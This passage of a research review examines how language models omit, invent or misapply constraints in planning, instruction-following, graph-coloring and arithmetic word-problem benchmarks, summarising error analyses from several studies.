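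The table gives omissions as a share of each model's failures. Qwen3-32B failed almost every problem, so its omission share, the lowest in the table, doesn't show that it is the best at remembering constraints. For a fairer comparison, each share can be multiplied by the model's failure rate. Omission was then the primary error on at most 6% of all problems for GPT-5.4, 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4% for Qwen3-32B. (The true figures are slightly lower if a model left some answers blank.) The same method gives about 24% for GPT-5.4 and 83% for Qwen3-32B for wrong calculations and assignments, so most of the gap between strong and weak models comes from errors in applying constraints.

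Giving each failure a single label probably hides some omissions, especially in weak models. If an answer both forgets a rest day and miscounts the nurses, the table records only one of these errors. The labels also describe final answers, so a model whose answer omits a condition may have noted it in its trace and dropped it later. No label covers invented constraints, so if a model wrongly declared a problem impossible, the failure would have to go under another heading.

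### Conditions that the user never mentions

In PlanningBench the prompt contains every condition. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents (models that can call software tools) on tasks where they must find some of the conditions themselves. The travel tasks ask for a minute-by-minute itinerary, and the agent searches databases of trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. The shopping tasks ask for the best set of products, taking sizes, delivery times and coupons into account. The researchers adjusted the databases so that each task has exactly one best solution, and a program scores the result.

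Some constraints are explicit, like a request for a three-star hotel. Others are implicit, and the agent has to find them in the databases or infer them from common sense. In a sample itinerary for Nanjing, an agent handles an implicit constraint well by scheduling a 23-minute wait when it reaches the Nanjing Museum at 8:37, before the doors open.

To find out what goes wrong, Zhang and colleagues annotated 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking switched on, 80 from travel and 60 from shopping. They sorted the errors into three groups:

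- **Gathering information.** The agent doesn't look up a travel time, uses the wrong tool, or retrieves a price of ¥100 and writes ¥150 in the plan.
- **Local decisions.** The agent has the right information but breaks an explicit or implicit constraint, for example by trying to book four seats on a flight that has two left.
- **Global optimization.** The parts of the plan don't fit together. Two activities overlap, the same type of restaurant comes up again and again, or the shopping cart misses the best combination of items and coupons.

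Global optimization errors were the largest group, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. Violations of implicit constraints came to 86 in travel and 21 in shopping. One attempt can contain several errors, so 80 failed trips could produce 101 errors of one kind. For the same reason, these counts can't be converted into the percentage of attempts that failed for a given reason.

Overbooking a flight after seeing how many seats remain comes closest to an omitted constraint. A travel time that the agent never looked up is different, because the condition was missing before planning began. The wrong price is an invented fact, which can lead the agent to reject a trip within budget if the price is too high or accept one over budget if it is too low. The global group is harder to classify, because an agent could miss the cheapest cart by forgetting a coupon, miscalculating a discount or imposing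 a restriction that nobody asked for.

An agent is sometimes supposed to apply conditions that the user never mentioned. Travel scores, for example, include 21 common-sense checks, one of which is whether the activities are varied. Adding conditions would be an error in a logic puzzle, where the text is meant to be complete.

According to the benchmark's website, Qwen's *DeepPlanning*, the team corrected the reference answers for some shopping tasks in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.5's shopping accuracy rose from 45.0% to 51.4% on the revised version, so some of the 60 shopping failures annotated in the error analysis may have been correct answers. Its travel accuracy stayed at 22.7%. The later Claude Opus 4.6 reached 61.5% on travel, so its mix of errors may differ from Opus 4.5's.

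### When a trace mentions a rule and the answer breaks it

Thinking greatly improved some models' results on the travel tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 6.7% of the tasks without thinking and 22.7% with it, and GPT-5.2 went from 0.4% to 35.0%. Qwen3.5-Plus, however, did slightly better without thinking. A study from June 2026 suggests that the benefit depends on the kind of constraint.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, used Qwen3 models because their thinking can be switched on or off. With thinking on, the model writes a trace before its answer; with it off, the same model receives the same request followed by an empty thinking section and answers directly. He ran five sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 300 words or using no commas.

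Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which Qwen3 followed every instruction by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 types of instruction into three groups by how thinking affected them, then applied the same grouping to four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family.

| Group | Examples | Change with thinking, Qwen3 (points) | Change with thinking, Hunyuan (points) |
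|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Total word count, limit on a letter, number of highlighted sections | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision (9 types) | No commas, all lowercase, exact closing phrase, reply in a given language | −8.5 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Neutral (11 types) | Valid JSON, number of bullet points, required keywords | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

The Qwen3 column pools all instructions, while the Hunyuan column gives the range across models after averaging over instruction types, so the signs are easier to compare than the sizes. Senthil Kumar defined the groups from the Qwen3 results, which partly explains the contrast in that column. The four Hunyuan models are the real test, and all of them showed the same pattern. Thinking helped with rules that require counting or coordination across the whole answer and hurt with rules that a single wrong character or word can break.

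Longer answers account for much of the harm. Thinking made the final answer longer on average at every Qwen3 size, and a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss on precision rules shrank from 8.5 points to between 1.6 and 2.3. This comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it can't show exactly how much of the harm came from length.

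He also tested whether models fail because they forget the rule. A small network trained to rank search results scored how closely passages of each trace matched the instruction. On planning rules, this score was almost uncorrelated with success (about 0.02). The average score was highest in cases where the model passed without thinking and failed with it, although there were only 39 of these. On precision rules, the correlation was slightly negative with this measure and positive with a looser one, so no firm conclusion is possible. A relevance score can't show whether the model used the passage, but these results make it unlikely that forgetting the rule explains most failures on planning rules.

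In one of his examples, Qwen3-1.7B was asked for two poems totaling at least 300 words, and it planned in its trace to write at least 150 words for each. Its answer had 247 words but ended with a note giving the word count as 300. The model applied the length requirement when planning but not when writing, so this is an omitted constraint under the definition used here.

Qwen3-4B had to write a rubric for evaluating an employee in which the letter *i* appeared fewer than six times. It kept track of this limit throughout its trace, most of which it spent counting, but it miscounted and checked only the headings. It found an *i* in "Teamwork", which has none, and missed the one in "Punctuality". After settling on five for the headings, it wrote a full rubric under them and still reported a total of five, when the real total was 69.

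In both cases the model could plan for the rule while writing the trace, but it could not check compliance until the answer was finished. Mentioning a rule in the trace doesn't check the answer against it. Precision rules pose a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a model can know that commas are forbidden and still write one out of habit.

In a last experiment on instructions that the model followed only with thinking on or only with it off, Senthil Kumar copied internal activity from the successful run's reading of the prompt into the failed run, one component at a time, and had the model answer again. At least one copy fixed the answer in 52% of the 156 precision failures but only 31% of the 59 planning failures. This fits the idea that success on planning rules depends more on work done during the trace. But the two groups aren't directly comparable, because the precision failures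 occurred with thinking on and the planning failures with it off.

### Invented edges in graph coloring

Counting invented constraints requires a problem whose real constraints form a complete list. Graph coloring has this property. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. The task is to give each vertex one of *k* colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. If *E* is the set of edges and *f*(*v*) is the color of vertex *v*, the constraints are

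$$f(u) \neq f(v) \quad \text{for every edge } \{u,v\} \in E.$$

Each edge in the graph is one constraint. A model omits a constraint when it ignores an edge, and invents one when it treats two unconnected vertices as connected.

In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) tested six reasoning models from five companies: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Grok 3 Mini Beta, o1-mini, and o3-mini. They ran o3-mini and Grok at several levels of reasoning effort. The main set had 500 random graphs, each with 8 vertices, 14 to 23 of the 28 possible edges, and 4 available colors. A valid coloring existed for 306 of the graphs.

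Every problem came in two wordings. The Math version numbered the vertices from 0 to 7 and listed the edges as pairs. The Friends version described eight people, from Alice to Heather, who were going to a party in colored shirts and didn't want to match any of their friends. Both versions listed every connection and asked the model to give a valid plan or answer "Impossible". Each model answered each version five times, giving 2,500 answers per wording.

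A model can fail a graph coloring task in three ways. It can give an invalid coloring for a graph that has a valid one, give a coloring for a graph that has none, or say that a colorable graph can't be colored. Ignoring an edge can lead to either of the first two errors, and inventing an edge can lead to the third.

False "impossible" answers were the most common error in every case but one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the colorable graphs wrong in the Math wording and more than 20% in the Friends wording. At their high settings, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in Math, while in Friends o3-mini made two and Grok made five. Grok's five errors were the exception, with two false "impossible" answers and three invalid colorings, and these came from two distinct responses that the model repeated word for word.

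A model that wrongly answers "impossible" may have invented an edge, or it may have failed to find a coloring. The researchers therefore used purpose-built programs to search the models' writing for claims about edges that weren't in the prompt, and checked the apparent errors by hand. They searched the traces of the models that showed them. Gemini and o3-mini (high) gave only explanations with their final answers, so the researchers searched those instead. o1-mini and the lower o3-mini settings gave too little detail to search. The programs could miss some claims, so the counts are approximate lower bounds.

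For each false "impossible" answer with an invented edge, they then asked whether the verdict would have been right if the edge had been real. This was true for:

- 33 of 39 false "impossible" answers by DeepSeek-R1 in the Math wording (85%)
- 15 of 16 by Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in the Friends wording (94%)
- 17 of 143 by Grok 3 Mini (low) in the Math wording (12%)

Invented edges therefore appear to explain most of DeepSeek-R1's false verdicts under this wording but only a small part of Grok's. Some of Grok's other errors may involve edges that the search missed. The rest must have another cause, such as a faulty search for a coloring.

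Many responses contained an invented edge but did not end in a false verdict. Sometimes the graph was impossible to color anyway, or it remained colorable even with the extra edge. The researchers also saw many traces in which the model corrected the mistake, but they had no practical way to count them.

The models most often invented edges between the last vertices in the list, even though the random graphs treated all vertices alike. In Math the most common invented edge was usually the one between 6 and 7, and in Friends it was the friendship between George and Heather, the last two names. When the researchers gave o3-mini (high) and Grok 3 Mini (high) larger problems, with 12 vertices and 6 colors, the most common one was again between the last pair, 10 and 11 or Kathy and Larry. Error rates on these larger graphs were no more than a few percent, but they were much higher than on the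 8-vertex graphs.

### Testing the cause without reading the trace

A trace may be unfaithful, so an edge invented in it might have nothing to do with the answer. The researchers therefore needed a test that used only final answers, which was possible because the models had a bias toward the last pair of vertices.

They generated 400 new colorable graphs with 20 to 23 edges. They made a second, adversarial set in the same way, except that each graph had to have no edge between vertices 6 and 7 and had to become impossible to color if that edge were added. Every valid coloring of such a graph must give 6 and 7 the same color, because a coloring that gave them different colors would still work after the edge was added. A model that treats 6 and 7 as connected will therefore reject every correct answer to an adversarial problem.

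Across almost all models and both wordings, errors were more frequent on the new dense graphs than on the original colorable graphs, and more frequent still on the adversarial graphs. If the invented edges were only a feature of the writing, the choice of graphs should have made little difference. Nearly all the errors were false "impossible" answers. The pattern was less clear for the models that made few errors. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini (low), the share of false verdicts that an invented edge could explain was low on the original graphs and much higher on the adversarial ones.

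The second increase is more informative because the dense and adversarial graphs had the same range of edge counts. However, the adversarial graphs may still be more tightly constrained. Every dense graph has at least one missing edge that would make coloring impossible if added. In the adversarial graphs, the edge between 6 and 7 must be one of these, and this requirement tends to select graphs that have several. A valid coloring could therefore be harder to find even without an invented edge.

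Another experiment in the paper makes this explanation less likely, at least for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Heyman and Zylberberg compared 711 graphs with 19 or 20 edges according to how easily a solver could color them one vertex at a time without backtracking. Among graphs with the same number of edges, the two models tended to make fewer errors on those that should have been harder. The researchers couldn't explain this, but it suggests that the difficulty of searching for a coloring isn't the main source of the false verdicts.

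The researchers did not count forgotten edges directly. An invented edge usually appears in the trace as a false statement that a program can find, but a forgotten edge may leave nothing to find, because a model can take an edge into account without mentioning it. The researchers inferred from the final answers that models forgot edges much less often than they invented them. Frequent forgetting should have led to more invalid colorings, and more attempts to color graphs that have no valid coloring.

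This inference is reasonable but may understate how often models overlook edges while reasoning. A model that has found a coloring can check it against the list of edges and fix any conflict, and the final answer then shows no sign of the overlooked edge. A model that concludes the task is impossible has no finished coloring to check. Invented edges may therefore be more likely than overlooked ones to affect the final answer.

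### Which error dominates on which task

In graph coloring, the models of 2024 and 2025 seem to have invented constraints much more often than they omitted them, although only the invented constraints were counted directly. In PlanningBench, models applied constraints wrongly far more often than they omitted them. In DeepPlanning, Claude Opus 4.5 had the most trouble making all the parts of a plan work together, and on travel tasks it also broke many implicit constraints. The IFEval results don't show which kind of error is most common, because they measure how thinking changes compliance.

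These differences partly reflect which errors are visible in each task. Graph coloring allows "Impossible" as an answer, so an invented constraint can produce a distinctive error. The travel and shopping tasks all have a solution, so an agent that invents a constraint will probably return a worse plan, which looks like poor optimization. PlanningBench and DeepPlanning also involve many more kinds of condition than graph coloring, where a single rule applies to every edge, so there are more conditions to forget.

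The percentages can't be compared directly because each has a different base:

| Study | What the figure measures | Where the researchers looked |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Share of failed answers, with one error type per answer | Final answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Number of errors, with several possible per attempt | Failed attempts by one model, including tool use |
| Senthil Kumar | Change in the share of instructions followed when thinking is on | Final answers, with a separate analysis of traces |
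| Heyman and Zylberberg | Share of false "impossible" answers that an invented edge would make correct | Traces or explanations |

For example, omission accounted for 11.6% of DeepSeek-R1's classified failures on PlanningBench, while in another study an invented edge could explain 85% of its false "impossible" answers in the Math wording. The second figure covers only the kind of failure that invention is most likely to cause, so it isn't evidence that DeepSeek-R1 invents constraints seven times as often as it omits them. To compare the two errors directly, researchers would have to give the same model one set of possible and impossible problems and check each trace for both. Arithmetic word problems come closer to this, because their short solutions make it easier to see whether the model left out a quantity it needed or used an irrelevant one.

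## Invalid steps in arithmetic word problems

An arithmetic word problem describes some quantities in ordinary language and asks for another. A solver has to turn the description into calculations and carry them out. Infeasible actions are rare because a model can add or multiply any two numbers at any point. Whether a calculation is valid depends on what the numbers stand for, so a checker has to compare each step with the problem's text.

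### Types of error

Suppose a full tank holds 40 liters of water. Someone drains 12 liters, 6 of which are warm, and then uses half of what remains. How much water is left? The answer is 14 liters, because 40 − 12 = 28 and 28 ÷ 2 = 14. The water's temperature doesn't matter.

A model can get this wrong in several ways:

| Error | What goes wrong | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | The operation is right but the result is wrong | 40 − 12 = 27, and half of 27 is 13.5 | 13.5 |
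| Missing step | The solution leaves out a necessary operation | 40 − 12 = 28 | 28 |
| Misreading | The solution gets the described situation wrong | Half of the full tank is 20, so 40 − 12 − 20 = 8 | 8 |
| Irrelevant detail | The solution uses a number that has no bearing on the question | 40 − 12 − 6 = 22, and half of 22 is 11 | 11 |
| Step that does not follow | A step contradicts earlier steps or has no basis in them | 40 − 12 = 28, and half of the remaining 30 is 15 | 15 |

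The missing step in this example is an omitted constraint, because the model never applies the condition that someone used half of the remainder. Subtracting the warm water is an invented constraint, because the problem contains no statement that another 6 liters left the tank. The misreading is both, because it replaces a stated condition with a different one.

The final answer often doesn't show which error a model made. A model that correctly reaches 14 and then subtracts the 6 warm liters also answers 8. A faulty solution can even give the right answer. For example, a model might take half of the full tank, which is 20 liters, and subtract the 6 warm liters to get 14. The same calculation, 20 − 6, would be valid if the 6 stood for half of the 12 drained liters, and only the words around the numbers show which quantity the 6 represents.

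### Errors in an early model

In 2022, Wei and colleagues did an early error analysis of this kind on LaMDA 137B, a Google model that solved only 14.3% of the GSM8K benchmark. They read 50 of its wrong solutions and sorted them by what it would take to correct the reasoning.

| Correction needed | Share of wrong solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the arithmetic | 8% | 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 instead of 600 |
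| Change the numbers in an equation | 16% | 15 hours a week multiplied by 30, the hourly wage, instead of 50 weeks |
| Add one step | 22% | Two recipes have 20 and 40 instructions, and the model answers 40 without adding them |
| Rewrite much of the solution | 54% | Gretchen's coins, described below |

In one problem, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver. The model subtracted 30 from 110 and concluded that she had 80 silver coins and 30 gold ones, which gives her fewer gold coins than silver. The correct numbers are 70 gold and 40 silver. Almost all of the 27 solutions in this group involved a misreading. Eight were also incoherent, meaning some statements didn't follow from earlier ones or contradicted basic knowledge of the world. One solution, about the share of students in a dance class, included the equation (25 + 20) − (25 + 20) = 100%.

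Calculation errors were common but seldom the only problem. In 34% of the wrong solutions, a calculation error appeared alongside some other error. When Wei and colleagues had a program redo the arithmetic in the model's equations, accuracy on GSM8K rose by only about three percentage points.

### Prompts aimed at particular errors

In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce missing steps and calculation errors by changing the prompt "let's think step by step", which comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022).

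The new prompt contained instructions to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out step by step. A longer version, called PS+, added instructions to extract the relevant variables and their numbers, calculate intermediate results, and pay attention to calculation and common sense. Both versions were followed by a second prompt for the final number.

The researchers used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, and examined its errors on 100 GSM8K problems. Each wrong answer received one label.

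| Prompt | Wrong answers out of 100 | Calculation errors | Missing steps | Misreadings | Accuracy on all 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 46 | 7 | 12 | 27 | 56.4% |
| Plan, then solve | 43 | 7 | 10 | 26 | 58.2% |
| PS+ | 39 | 5 | 7 | 27 | 59.3% |

PS+ reduced the number of missing steps and calculation errors, but misreadings stayed at 27, so they rose from 59% to 69% of the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misreadings remain and leave them to future work. The counts are small, so the changes may be partly due to chance, but PS+ also improved accuracy by 5.8 to 8.0 points on five other arithmetic benchmarks.

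The plan seems to matter more than the list of variables. A prompt that asked the model to extract the variables and then solve the problem, without mentioning a plan, lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 50.5%.

Sampling several solutions helped much more than rewording the prompt. Taking the most common answer from ten solutions to each problem raised accuracy with PS+ from 58.7% to 73.7%, which removed about 36% of the errors. In the sample of 100, slightly less than that share of the errors were something other than misreadings, so voting probably corrected some misreadings too. That would mean the model could interpret some of these problems correctly, but not reliably.

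Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*, targeted misreading directly. They argued that long problems often contain material that distracts a model from the question. Their method has three stages:

1. The model extracts the core question from the problem.
2. It lists the information needed to answer that question.
3. It receives the original problem together with both extracts and solves it step by step.

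Compared with "let's think step by step", this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 78.9% to 82.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 94.6% to 97.1% for GPT-4. GPT-4's wrong answers fell from about 71 to about 38. With PS+, GPT-4 scored 94.3%, no better than with "let's think step by step".

The gain may not come entirely from better reading. In a sample of 300 problems, the method reduced errors of all three types, including calculation errors. Better reading could prevent some missing steps, but it is less obvious why it would improve arithmetic.

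### The same problems with new numbers

By 2024 the leading models solved about 95% of GSM8K, and researchers suspected that some had seen its questions during training. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models.

Gemma2-9b-it, a small open model from Google, scored 87.0% on the original 100 questions and 79.1% on the new versions. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. The researchers suggested that the original questions had leaked into some models' training data. They also hypothesized that language models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

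Larger numbers are another possible explanation for the drop in accuracy. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 ICLR Blogposts article, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov examined the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues published as an illustration. The original question has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. They measured two small models' accuracy on additions of various sizes and used it to estimate the chance of doing all three of the problem's calculations correctly. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points between the two sets of questions. For Llama3-8B the gap was only 0.8 points, and all these estimates come from a single template.

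Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked arithmetic in another way, by extracting the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a solution contains four calculations, the chance of getting all of them right falls by about two points, from 95.7% to 93.4%. The model's accuracy fell by nearly eight points, so calculation errors probably explain only part of the drop.

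Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. Their statistical model accounted for the fact that the 50 versions of each question are not independent. Tested individually, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. The accuracy of the other 12 may also have changed, since 100 original questions are few for detecting a drop of several percentage points.

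The researchers also measured how large the numbers in each question were. For the set *N* of whole numbers written as digits in the question, they calculated

$$\gamma = \sum_{n \in N} \log_{10} n.$$

The tank problem contains 40, 12 and 6, so γ ≈ 1.60 + 1.08 + 0.78 = 3.46. Multiplying all three numbers by ten would raise γ by 3. The new versions contained larger numbers than the original questions, and once the researchers controlled for γ, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

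They then varied the worked examples in the prompt to find out what was going wrong. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests it had been making calculation errors. Gemma-2b's disappeared when its solutions began with a list of the given quantities and the target, so it may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. The hypothesis of Mirzadeh and colleagues may therefore be right for some models, but the results don't support it for all. These diagnoses are inferred from accuracy alone, and all 20 models are older and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

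Mirzadeh and colleagues later agreed that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and her co-authors. But they rejected those assumptions because someone who truly understands a problem should not start failing when only the names change.

### Adding a detail that does not matter

In the best-known part of *GSM-Symbolic*, a separate test called GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added to each problem a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

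The researchers also made harder versions of the problems by adding conditions that do affect the answer. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The hardest version lowers the rate again after 25 minutes and discounts bills above $10. The table compares the two kinds of added information.

| Model | Problems of ordinary difficulty | With up to two relevant conditions added | With an irrelevant statement added |
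|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

For every model in the table, the irrelevant statement lowered the score more than the relevant conditions did. The difference was clearest for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which handled the harder problems without difficulty but lost 15 points when the problems included an irrelevant statement. Problem length was evidently not the main obstacle for this model.

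Worked examples didn't solve the problem either. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement, and accuracy generally stayed low, although a few weaker models improved considerably. When the eight examples were instead other problems with irrelevant statements, Llama-3-8B's accuracy didn't change and Phi-3's fell slightly. The researchers concluded that models tend to turn statements into operations without understanding them. For example, models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

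### Were the added details really irrelevant?

Another explanation is that the models made a reasonable guess about what the question meant. People seldom mention a detail in a math problem unless it matters, so a solver might infer that the smaller kiwis shouldn't count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the test needed new ones. For each of 945 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a statement that was meant to be irrelevant. GPT-5.5 then classified each statement as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and found only 117 (12%) irrelevant.

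One statement was that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February, although the question was about a later total. A statement that an item had cost €12 the month before was ambiguous because it gave the item two possible prices.

With all 945 statements, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. With the 117 truly irrelevant ones, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these drops was statistically significant. The post concludes that the original findings "no longer describe the current frontier".

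That conclusion needs some care, because GPT-4o was also in the original study. Its drop disappeared along with the others when the ambiguous statements were removed, so the choice of statements explains the result better than progress since 2024 does. The selection may also have made the test too easy. A language model decided which statements were clearly irrelevant, and other language models may find those easy to dismiss. The boundary is uncertain, since Claude Opus, judging the same set, accepted 36% of the statements. The drops weren't significant with its selection either.

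Ambiguity can't explain all of the published errors. In GSM-NoOp's kiwi problem, the smaller kiwis still count toward the total. In another GSM-NoOp problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices. The problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year and asks how much he should pay now. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview reduced every price by 10% and answered $261.90. No reasonable reading of "now" supports that answer. Without the full set of problems, nobody outside the original team can tell how many of the failures were plain errors and how many were defensible readings.

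### Right answers from faulty steps

Accuracy figures don't show whether a correct answer was reached through invalid steps. Wei and colleagues checked for this in 50 of LaMDA 137B's correct GSM8K solutions. One problem asks how many of 36 penguins are left after a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model calculated 12 for each group and then gave 12 as the answer, without working out the remainder. The answer was right only because the remaining third is also 12. The paper's main text reports two such coincidences, but the detailed list in its appendix has one.

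The number of invalid steps depends on how strictly one reads the reasoning. In one problem, 14 of 40 pieces of pie remained, and the question was how many the guests had taken. The model wrote that the guests ate 14 and that 26 were left, then correctly answered 26. Wei and colleagues counted this as correct logic with a minor imperfection, but under the definition used here, the claim that the guests ate 14 pieces is an invalid step.

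Wei and colleagues attributed the low number of coincidentally correct answers to the format, since it is hard to guess a number by luck. Guessing is much easier on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* reports incorrect reasoning in 22% of the correct answers examined on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Typically, the model couldn't narrow the options to one and listed several, and the first happened to be right.

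Results for plain addition differ greatly from those for word problems. According to *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024), over 60% of addition samples combined incorrect steps with a correct answer, and for GPT-4 the figure was 74%. In multiplication, the steps were often correct but the answer was wrong, because the models failed to collect the intermediate results or added them incorrectly. Addition probably differs from GSM8K because a model can often add two numbers without writing anything down, so errors in the written steps need not affect the sum. In a word problem, the model usually has to work out several quantities in turn.

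In the same paper, 28% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses on ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction, had the right answer but faulty reasoning, including made-up facts. All these figures come from models released before today's reasoning models, so they don't measure current error rates.

### Where such errors survive

Leading models have little room left to improve on grade-school problems. GPT-4 reached 97% on GSM8K with the right prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 coped with details that were clearly irrelevant. Researchers have to look at individual steps or longer problems to find the remaining errors.

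Step-level benchmarks such as ProcessBench test whether a model can find the step in a solution that human annotators marked as the first error. The score measures how well the model checks solutions it is given, not how often it makes errors in its own.

Li and colleagues found that the traces of Qwen3-8B, a small model, often contained invalid steps on the 24 Game, but its correct answers rarely depended on one.

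Strong models still give wrong final answers to longer practical problems. In PlanningBench, wrong calculations or assignments were the main error even for GPT-5.4. This category also covers wrong choices of people, times or goods, so the share due to arithmetic alone is unknown.

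## Why written steps depart from the problem

Different causes can produce the same wrong step. When Qwen3-8B wrote a step that picked up an orange block with a red one on top of it, it may have had no complete record of the blocks, or it may have followed a familiar order of moves without working out whether they applied. It may also have treated one of its own earlier statements as fact, carried forward a small error, or checked the move badly. Researchers have proposed each of these as a general explanation for wrong steps, and more than one can apply to the same trace.

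### The model never writes the problem down

*Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* contains the fullest statement of this explanation. Solving a problem reliably requires a record of the objects involved, what can change about them, the available actions and the constraints. Ordinary prompts for step-by-step reasoning don't ask for this record, so the model keeps track of the state partly in its internal activity and partly in scattered remarks, and the record gets worse as the trace grows. A step can then fit the one before it and still break a rule from the start of the problem.

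Most of the evidence comes from prompts that make the model state the problem's conditions first, and much of it consists of selected examples. *Constraint-First Reasoning* (2026) describes geometry problems in which several algebraic solutions look plausible and only the figure's orientation or a quantity's sign rules out the wrong ones. Writing down those conditions before starting the algebra helped, but the examples were chosen because the method worked on them.

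A comparison in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also favors written records. Its models wrote out a counter and read it back at every step, and the counter stayed accurate. In an earlier study with 196 dependent tool calls, models had to track the round number without writing it down, and they lost count. However, the two tasks differ in other ways, and the written counter only required adding one.

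The main objection is that models also break rules when everything is in writing. A written record helps only if the model writes it correctly and then uses it. The graph coloring prompts listed every edge, but models still invented new ones. Stechly and colleagues showed models examples that spelled out the state and the preconditions for every action, but this helped little. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) told models to write the resulting state after each operation, and accuracy still collapsed on long problems.

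### Do models stop attending to the constraints?

A model uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens. For each new token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Researchers can therefore measure how much weight falls on the part of the prompt that states a constraint.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, did this for prompts with checkable instructions. They had each model answer once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning, which lowered accuracy on the IFEval benchmark for 13 of 14 models. GPT-4o marked the words that stated each constraint. If *C* is the set of those tokens, *A* the set of answer tokens, and *a*<sub>t,j</sub> the average weight that answer token *t* gives to prompt token *j* in one layer of the network, constraint attention in that layer is

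$$\beta = \frac{1}{|A|\,|C|}\sum_{t \in A}\sum_{j \in C} a_{t,j}.$$

In most cases β was lower after reasoning. On IFEval, the average drop was larger for answers that reasoning had worsened than for those it had improved. The published comparison comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model.

Part of the drop is built into the measure, because the weights must add up to one and a long trace takes weight away from the prompt merely by adding tokens. The difference between the two groups is more informative, but it is still a correlation, and studies disagree about the role of length. Li, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful link between reasoning length and how well models followed instructions. But *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reports that longer traces led to worse compliance, and suggests that the growing distance between question and answer may be one reason.

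Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, tested whether models pay less attention to their own earlier conclusions as the distance from the answer grows. They took traces for 60 competition math problems, identified the key conclusions in each, and inserted blank filler between those conclusions and the answer. They measured raw attention scores, before the weights are scaled to add up to one, so the filler couldn't lower the scores just by competing for weight. When the distance grew by 40%, the score fell by 19.2% in Qwen3-8B and 3.3% in the larger Gemma-4-31B. The experiment didn't measure attention to the problem's constraints or test whether the weaker attention caused mistakes.

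The researchers also had models pause, summarize their conclusions and continue with the summary nearby in the text. Three pauses raised accuracy by an average of 1.65 points across 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Restating the question seems to have added little. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, adding the key conclusions to a finished trace gave the correct answer a probability of 0.545, and adding the question as well raised it to 0.557.

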